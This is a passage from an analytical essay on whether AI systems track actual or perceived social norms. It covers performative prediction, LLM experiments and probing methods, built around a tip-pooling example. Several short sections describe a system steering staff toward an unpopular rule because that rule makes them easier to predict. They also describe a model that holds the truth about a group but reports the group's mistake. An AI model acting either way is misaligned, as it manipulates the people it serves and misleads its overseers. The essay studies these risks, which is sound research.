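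Following the perceived norm avoids that surprise. Leibo and colleagues come closest to recommending it, although they define norms by what people do in public, not by what they believe about one another. On their account, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it across a large group of strangers. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip that its target never hears. (A staff of 20 who know each other is too small to have a norm in this strict sense, but Leibo and colleagues think that small groups' patterns of approval also help to determine what is appropriate.)

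Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn from the same signals that people do. A chatbot in an online community could learn from members' complaints and praise, and from moderators' past decisions to ban people. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the obvious danger with Tay, a chatbot that a group of users deliberately taught to speak offensively. They suggest that developers test a newly learned norm before letting it affect what a system does.

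Records of sanctions capture enforcement, which surveys of private opinion miss. In the model by Centola and colleagues, the number of dissenters needed to end a norm depends on how many people enforce it, even if private opinions stay the same. But these records can't show whether the people enforcing the norm sincerely support it.

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour can be harmful. They cite Prentice and Miller's research on student drinking as a case where it leads people to harm themselves, and note that it can suppress the conversations that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian government is. They still reject the idea that AI should look for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares. They think societies contain deep disagreements that no amount of information would remove, and that people live together by managing these conflicts. This is a good argument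 against assuming that everyone secretly agrees, but it is weaker in the second restaurant, where nearly everyone does secretly agree.

### Informed agreement and its limits

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people they affect have negotiated. They argue that much current training already works a little like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like them. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard and should not themselves be the target. For a system that divides tips, the role might be that of a good payroll clerk, who records hours accurately, applies the rule the staff have agreed on, and tells them if something looks wrong.

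The staff still have to settle on a rule, and their misperception of each other's views can carry over into the negotiation. If the owner asks for a show of hands, many of the doubters may vote for equal shares because they expect everyone else to. A secret ballot would probably produce a large majority for splitting by hours. The two methods lead to different rules even though nobody's private opinion has changed, so a designer who promises to follow "what the staff agree" also has to specify how they will reach agreement.

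Tan and colleagues also allow a system to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, because real negotiations take a lot of time and resources. Most of the staff would probably accept a split by hours if they knew how many colleagues favoured it. But they might also learn in the same conversation that two of the short-shift workers can't pay their rent, and decide to divide half the pot equally and half by hours, which gives £70 for a full shift and £45 for a short one. Since different information could lead to different agreements, there may be no single answer to what the staff would accept if informed.

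Changing values pose a related difficulty. Tan and colleagues point out that someone who learns new facts ends up with better-informed preferences, but someone whose values drift, or adapt to an oppressive situation, does not. A system that predicts what people would come to accept therefore has to distinguish informing them from wearing them down. In a restaurant, it may be simpler for the owner to read out the survey and let the staff decide than to predict what they would accept.

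More information may not help the women who accept half shares, because they already know how the pot is divided and what their colleagues think. Of the four targets, only a moral standard that doesn't depend on the staff's acceptance reliably rules out the half-share rule.

But someone has to supply the standard. In the second restaurant, one person could appeal to the work each worker did, another to equality, and a third to need. Tan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. They object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

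If designers instead train a system on people's moral judgements, wrong labels become a problem again. Tan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system trained on the majority view will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, or giving the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. These methods would help where a minority sees a wrong that others overlook, but they would not help the women with half shares, because those women don't object.

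A designer can combine targets. Valentini holds that acceptance can settle which of several permissible rules people should follow. This suggests that a moral standard could rule out half shares for women, and the staff could then choose among the remaining rules by secret ballot. People would still disagree about which rules to exclude, but they would have fewer questions to settle than if they needed a complete theory of fair pay.

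### When a system's answers change the norm

So far the staff's norm has stayed the same while a system learned about it, but if the staff listen to the system, its answers can change the norm. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. It is plausible that this happens when staff consult a system about their own rules. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that it happens whenever a model's predictions concern people, which seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody hears has no effect.

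Suppose the system announces each week what percentage of the second restaurant's staff will openly back equal shares. The two sincere believers always back them, and one of the 18 doubters always argues for hours. The other 17 support whichever side they hear has the majority. Let p be the announced percentage and f(p) the percentage who then back equal shares:

- If p is above 50%, the 17 join the two believers, and f(p) = 19/20 = 95%.
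- If p is below 50%, the 17 join the dissenter, and f(p) = 2/20 = 10%.

An announcement p comes true if the support that follows it, f(p), equals p. Such a value is called a fixed point, and here there are two, 95% and 10%. If the system first announces 60%, support comes in at 95%, the system changes its forecast to 95%, and the forecast is correct every week from then on. If it starts at 40%, its forecast soon settles at 10% and is then also correct every week. The staff's private opinions are the same in both cases, so the system's first forecast determines which rule they live under.

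Suppose instead that people paid less attention to the forecast, so that f(p) = 20 + p/2, in percentage points. A forecast of 80% then leads to 60% support, 60% leads to 50%, and 50% leads to 45%. If each result becomes the next forecast, the forecasts approach 40% wherever they start, because each result is half as far from 40% as the forecast that produced it.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. They give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any continually updating method whose regret (how much worse it does than the best single model in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Systems that keep learning from their users may therefore tend to settle into stable points.

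At a stable point, the data can seem to confirm that the model is right. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never leads the model to change. In the restaurant, a developer who checked the forecast of 95% against the staff's behaviour would find it accurate every week, but wouldn't learn that 18 of the staff would prefer another rule.

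Stability doesn't even guarantee the most accurate predictions available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have a much larger error than the best model, once each model's effect on the data is counted. Suppose the system forecasts whether a randomly chosen worker backs equal shares, and the developer scores it by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. At a fixed point the average error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.09 at 10%. If training rewards the system for influencing the staff as well as for predicting them, it will favour announcing 95%, and so keep an unpopular rule in place because the staff are easier to predict under it.

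*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes ways to remove that incentive. Training can treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the prediction, so that a prediction does not improve its score by changing the outcome. Repeating this leads to honest predictions, but which fixed point the system reaches depends on accidents such as where it started. In the restaurant, this prevents the system from steering the staff towards 95%, but its first prediction could still lead them there by accident.

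The effect could be much larger outside one restaurant. Leibo and colleagues note that language models already produce value judgements about people's behaviour, and that these could change a culture's idea of what is appropriate if enough people read them. Developers may also train later models on text that earlier models wrote. The training data could then contain apparent evidence for a mistaken statement about a norm, even if nobody believed the statement at first.

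Suppose the system correctly tells the whole staff, "Most of you wrongly think that your colleagues favour equal shares." If the staff believe it, they correct their view of one another and it stops being true, so a statement like this can't be a fixed point. A developer who judged the system's statements by what the staff believed afterwards would mark this one wrong, and over time would train the system not to report pluralistic ignorance. To avoid this, the developer has to compare the statement with what the staff believed before they heard it.

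## Tests of whether language models keep the two apart

Training may do little to make a model represent a norm separately from what people believe about it, but only experiments can show whether trained models do so. Researchers can test this by asking a model about groups whose members misjudge one another and by examining its activations while it answers. They have done both, though mostly for other purposes.

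### Predicting what people believe about one another

The closest test so far uses the survey in which people in 125 countries guessed how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict the average guess in each country. The correct answer was that average, even if people had misjudged their compatriots. The models were versions of Claude, Llama, GPT and Gemini from 2024 and 2025, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

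The prompts came in eight versions. The shortest gave only the country, while the fullest also included people's average age, education and religiosity, several economic figures, the temperature, and the share of people who were actually willing to pay. The table shows errors in percentage points, and the gap is actual willingness minus the average guess.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
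|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, country name only | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Average error, name and actual willingness | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Average error, all information | 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Average predicted gap (true gap: 28.7) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Correlation of predicted and true gaps | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

With all the information, Claude did about as well as statistical models fitted to the survey itself, which were off by 4.7 to 4.8 points. GPT predicted people's guesses better from the country's name alone than when it was also given the share of people actually willing to pay. The true figure shifted its estimate of those guesses towards the actual share, as one would expect from a model that does not keep perception and fact well apart.

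The results from country names alone look impressive, but a model could get them without knowing much about any country. The best statistical yardstick is the error of someone who gives the correct worldwide average for every country. One of the fitted models explained about 59% of the variation between countries and was off by 4.79 points, so that person's error would be roughly

4.79 / √(1 − 0.59) ≈ 7.5 points.

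Claude's error was 7.6. It may have known only that people everywhere tend to guess a little under half.

Powdthavee and Geiger also removed or changed parts of the fullest prompt to see what the models relied on:

- Removing actual willingness raised Claude's error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2.
- Replacing high willingness with a low figure, and low with high, raised the error by 5.3 points for GPT, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's rose by 0.8, which could be chance.
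- Putting a poor country's name on a rich country's data, or the reverse, changed the errors by less than a point. So did swapping high and low national incomes.

Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models reason from the information in the prompt instead of recalling the survey. The name swap supports this for the fullest prompt, but it can't rule out recall when the prompt gives only the name. Three of the four models had training data extending past the survey's publication in February 2024.

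The small effect of reversing willingness is also puzzling. In Argentina, 62% of people were willing to pay and the average guess was about 38%. The altered prompt put willingness at 15%. Gemini's estimates were on average 14 points below the figure it received. If that gap had held here, it would have guessed about 1%, far below the actual 38%. Perhaps the models partly disregarded figures that looked implausible.

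### A correlation that is partly built in

The correlations in the table have a further problem. Let A be actual willingness in a country, P the average guess, and M the model's prediction of that guess. The true gap is A − P and the predicted gap is A − M. In the fullest condition the researchers gave the models A, and A appears in both gaps, so the gaps can rise and fall together even if M is uninformative. Suppose a model answers 43% for each of three invented countries:

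| Actual willingness (A) | Average guess (P) | Model's prediction (M) | True gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 43% | 35 | 37 |
| 65% | 42% | 43% | 23 | 22 |
| 50% | 40% | 43% | 10 | 7 |

The correlation between the gaps is above 0.99, although the model's predictions don't reflect how perceptions differ between the countries. The correlation can also be misleadingly low. Gemini's predictions stayed close to a fixed distance below A, so its predicted gaps hardly varied and its correlation was near zero. The average errors are a safer guide, because A cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other.

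Even a perfect score would not show that a model keeps the two apart, because the researchers either gave the models people's actual willingness or left it out, and never asked them to estimate it. A model that could predict only what people believe about one another would have passed. The test also covers only empirical expectations, not normative ones.

### Agents that hide their opinions

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for pluralistic ignorance in groups of language-model agents, which are copies of a model, each with its own instructions. The experiment used eight models and 100 invented scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each group of 20 agents, the prompts told 16 that they privately opposed the policy and four that they supported it. The prompts also told the opponents that most others seemed to be in favour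 and that they should fit in.

After stating their views in private, randomly chosen agents spoke in two rounds of group discussion. Between 64% (GPT-4o mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of opponents did not openly object. An open dissenter then asked in a message whether anyone else had concerns. This produced a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in no more than 26% for each of the other seven models.

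YS then removed both the remark about other people's views and the instruction to fit in. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, but the models reacted very differently:

| Model | Full prompt | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% |
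| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% |

YS takes this to show that conformity comes from the interaction between agents and not from the instructions. That conclusion is too strong, because the shorter prompt apparently still included a passage that identified the policy's endorsers to the agents. In the leaf-blower scenario, that passage also warned that opponents could look anti-environment.

The scoring is also crude. A program searched each public statement for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable", and counted it as conforming if it was supportive or neutral. An agent who only asked what the new equipment would cost would probably count as conforming. One who said "I understand the concerns, but I'm in favour" might count as an opponent. When people labelled 100 of GPT-4o mini's scenarios, they agreed with the program 82% of the time. They found more conformity than the program did (70% against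 58%), so the scoring probably didn't produce the effect in that model.

A more basic limit is that the experiment assigns the beliefs. Each opponent's prompt states its private view, and the full prompt also describes what the others seem to think, so the model doesn't have to work out either. A model can play someone who secretly dislikes equal shares by following the prompt, which is little evidence that it could recognise such a person without being told. The experiment therefore tests behaviour and leaves open which concepts produce it.

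A follow-up in YS comes closer to testing this. After the discussion, opponents from three models were asked to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, and the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi. These agents reported a group opinion different from their own, but if they had the full prompt, they may only have been repeating its information about the others. The reported figures for Kimi are also inconsistent, because the average could not be 42% if only 0.1% of the agents gave an estimate below 50%.

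Other researchers have had models play the students in Prentice and Miller's study of drinking at Princeton. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, scored four models on how well they reproduced the difference between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others. Without any description of the student they were playing, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1. But each part of the score is

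1 − |model's result − human result| / range of the scale.

The 11-point scale has a range of 10 and the real students' gap was 1.7, so a model that reported no gap would still score 1 − 1.7/10 = 0.83 on that part. The study is also famous, so its results may be in a model's training data.

### Predicting what people call appropriate

Models are very good at predicting average ratings of everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with 555 Americans' ratings of 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and were closer to the group's average than any participant's own ratings. Three later models came closer than at least 96% of participants.

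The comparison favours the models because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own. People rated kissing at the cinema 4.57 on average. A participant who doesn't mind it and answers 8 counts as wrong by 3.43 points, even if they know that others do mind.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate appropriateness, they mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. If so, the average rating measures the perceived norm, but if people are reporting their own opinions, it measures private attitudes. The average alone doesn't show which it measures, so a model that predicts it well could be tracking either.

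The models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the ratings did. For a typical situation, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. None of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. A model that gives a wrong answer about a real group may therefore lack information about that group, so a fair test of its concepts has to supply the facts about the group.

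### Questions about "should" and "would"

A few studies test models separately on what people do and what they ought to do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 stories in which someone breaks a norm, and asked 871 people how onlookers would react and how they should react. Six models then predicted whether onlookers would respond and whether they should, for example by gossiping or by confronting the offender. The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both misses and false alarms.

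The models scored higher on "would" questions than on "should" questions, with 0.69 against 0.62 when the onlookers were family or close friends, and 0.56 against 0.46 when they were colleagues or acquaintances. The models also expected too much punishment. When the onlookers were strangers, doing nothing was by far the most common answer among people, at 60%.

Rai and colleagues infer that models are better at learning what people do than at representing normative expectations. However, a participant who says what an onlooker should do is stating a personal normative belief. To measure a normative expectation, the researchers would have had to ask participants how they thought other people would answer. Their result shows that models do worse on "should" questions than on "would" questions, but it doesn't show whether models distinguish a person's own opinion from what that person thinks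 others believe.

The same gap appears in *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026). In each round of a game, 12 agents each decided how much of 10 units to give to a shared pot, then privately reported what contribution they thought typical and what they thought socially acceptable. By the end, agents agreed more about what was typical than about what was acceptable. But Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their "normative expectation" is first-order, since they did not ask agents about other agents' beliefs.

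In their experiment, later prompts included the agents' earlier reports, and merely asking for the reports raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. This matters for designing tests because asking about a belief can change what a model does next.

Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, varied a community's beliefs directly. The language models they tested advised a player in the Snowdrift game, where two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player receives $3 if at least one cooperates, and cooperating costs $1.50, which they split if both do it. A player therefore earns more by not cooperating if the partner cooperates ($3 rather than $2.25), and by cooperating if the partner doesn't ($1.50 rather than nothing).

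The researchers told three models what percentage of the community believed that cooperating was good. As this percentage rose, the models generally recommended cooperation less often, apparently because they treated approval of cooperation as evidence that the partner would cooperate and could be exploited. The trend reversed when the prompt said that the player also cared about conforming. In versions where the player also had to state publicly what others should do, the models recommended endorsing cooperation more often as the community's support grew, whether or not the prompt mentioned conforming.

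The models in Klingborg and colleagues' experiment could use a community's beliefs one way to choose an action and another way to choose a public statement. But the prompt gave them only one fact about the community. To test whether they can distinguish what people think from what people believe others think, a researcher has to include both in the prompt and make them differ.

When models must supply such second-order beliefs themselves, they can make errors that people don't. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret ambiguous material on behalf of different social groups. People exaggerated real differences between the groups, whereas the models produced differences unrelated to the human data.

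### Reading and changing a model's activations

A model's behaviour can't show how it reached an answer, so some researchers examine its internal calculations, usually with a linear probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many statements labelled true or false, records the activations h at one layer, or stage, of the calculation, and finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that identified true statements with 94% accuracy from activations in the 12th layer of a small Llama model.

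*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that truth probes probably pick up a mixture of what is true and what people widely believe, because models learn largely by imitating human text. This problem is worse for norms, because people's beliefs about a norm are correct in nearly every example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes work mainly for remembered facts and fail when the model has to calculate something first. A model usually has to calculate whether 20 people have a norm.

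Some probes can distinguish between different people's beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 on stories in which a character has a false belief. Probes on two small models could read both what the character believed and what the reader knew to be true. But the model's record of the character's belief shifted with changes of wording that should not have mattered.

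To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method, steering, pushes them along the direction the probe found:

h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering changed the two small models' answers, including on tasks the probe had not been trained for. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used the same formula on models that process both images and text, choosing the components whose activations differed most between true and false beliefs.

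Another method, an interchange intervention, copies activations from a model's run on one story into its run on another. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories such as one in which Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model outputs "coffee". The researchers then ran the model on a second story, with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, where the right answer was "tea".

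When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from late in the second calculation into the first, the model answered "tea", so those activations contained the answer itself. When they copied activations from somewhat earlier, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Those earlier activations held something like "the drink mentioned first", which in the original story is beer. This let them distinguish a reference to a belief's content from the content itself. They also found that when told that one character can see another, the model uses this to update its representation of what the first character believes.

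A model might keep two beliefs apart without storing them in different places. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) argues that the separation lies in how the model routes information. One experiment compared beliefs that a story states outright with beliefs that the model must infer from what a character can see. For each kind, the researchers found the part of the activations that controlled it and measured how well that part controlled the other kind, from 0 (no better than a random part) to 1 (full control). In models without further training to follow instructions, both scores were most of the way to 1, so the two kinds had nearly the same representation. Researchers could make the same measurement for a norm and the perceived norm.

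### A test for two concepts

A decisive test needs groups where the norm differs from the perceived norm and where a researcher can change one without changing the other.

The test needs only five versions of the restaurant. In each, 20 staff take equal envelopes from the manager without comment. Staff who don't privately favour equal shares favour a split by hours, and the three workers not counted in the third column have no view about the others. The norm in force is identified using Brennan and co-authors' definition, with "a significant proportion" set at more than half.

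| Restaurant | Privately favour equal shares | What 17 workers believe most of the staff favour | Norm in force | Perceived norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open support | 18 | Equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| Hidden opposition | 2 | Equal shares | None | Equal shares |
| Even split, thought to favour equal shares | 10 | Equal shares | None | Equal shares |
| Even split, thought to favour hours | 10 | Hours | None | Hours |
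| Hidden support | 18 | Hours | None | Hours |

Open support and hidden opposition differ in the norm but not in the perception, while the two even splits differ only in the perception. Hidden support has the same private opinions as open support, but no norm, because hardly anyone knows about the support. A model that merely counts private opinions would get this case wrong.

For each restaurant, the researcher asks the model which norm the staff have, if any, and which norm they believe they have. The first question has to say which definition of a norm to use, so that the model isn't marked wrong for using another philosopher's definition. (Bicchieri's definition would require different restaurants.) The researcher asks each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

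A model that always gave the perceived norm would be right about the norm only under open support. A model that counted private opinions would be right in three restaurants, and a model that always answered "none" would be right in four. The researcher should therefore give credit only for getting the whole set right, and should repeat the set with equal shares and hours swapped. Half the stories could state the numbers, and the other half could give only diaries and messages from which the model must work them out.

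### Why correct answers are not enough

A model could answer every question correctly without keeping separate track of the norm and people's perception of it as it reads. If the story states the numbers, the model could learn that "privately" points to one number and "believe" to another, then apply the definition. It could recognise a textbook example of pluralistic ignorance and give the expected kind of answer. It could also work out the distinction in writing when asked, yet never use it when dividing a tip pool.

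The next step is to try to alter them separately:

1. Record the model's activations at the end of each story, before any question appears.
2. Train one probe to read the norm and another to read the perceived norm, using stories in which the two differ as often as they agree, so that the first probe can't succeed by reading the perception.
3. Try both probes on stories about other rules, such as who works on public holidays.
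4. Copy the part that represents the norm from hidden opposition into open support. The answer about the norm should change from equal shares to none, and the answer about the perception should stay the same.
5. Copy the part that represents the perception from one even split into the other. The perceived norm should change from equal shares to hours, and the norm should still be none.
6. Repeat the copying with random parts of the same size, which should have little effect.

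The fifth step has to use the even splits because, under open support, changing what the staff believe would also remove their knowledge of one another's views. A model that applied the definition correctly would then change both answers.

The tests should also check whether the changes affect anything besides the answers to the two questions. After the perception changes, the model should predict that the staff will tell a new waiter something different about the rule. After the norm changes, it should give different advice to an owner who asks whether a new split would break a norm the staff really have.

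| Answers | Effect of changing one part | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when norm and perception differ | No separate parts found | The model probably treats them as one in these stories |
| Wrong when norm and perception differ | Each part can be changed separately | The model represents both but does not use both in its answers |
| Right | Both answers change together | The model relies on something shared, or the method changed too much at once |
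| Right | Changing the perception also changes the norm, but not the reverse | The model partly infers the norm from what people believe about it |
| Right | Only the matching answer changes | The model has two concepts that can vary independently |

The most troubling result for a developer would be a model that has separate parts for the two but still gives wrong answers. Like a human simulator, it would contain the truth about the group but report the group's mistake.

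Failing to find separate parts would be weaker evidence than finding them. If a model stores both facts in a shared place and separates them by routing, copying the stored values could change both answers even though the model can tell the facts apart. The researcher would then have to alter the references that determine which value the model retrieves, as Prakash and colleagues did with the drinks.

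A success would also apply only to the kinds of story in the test. In other situations, a model with both concepts may still act on the perceived norm. To find out whether the actual or the perceived norm guides its actions, a researcher could give it the staff's messages and a confidential survey, then ask it to divide Saturday's £1,200 by the norm the staff really have. The researcher could then change the actual norm and the perceived norm separately to see which change affects how the model divides the money.
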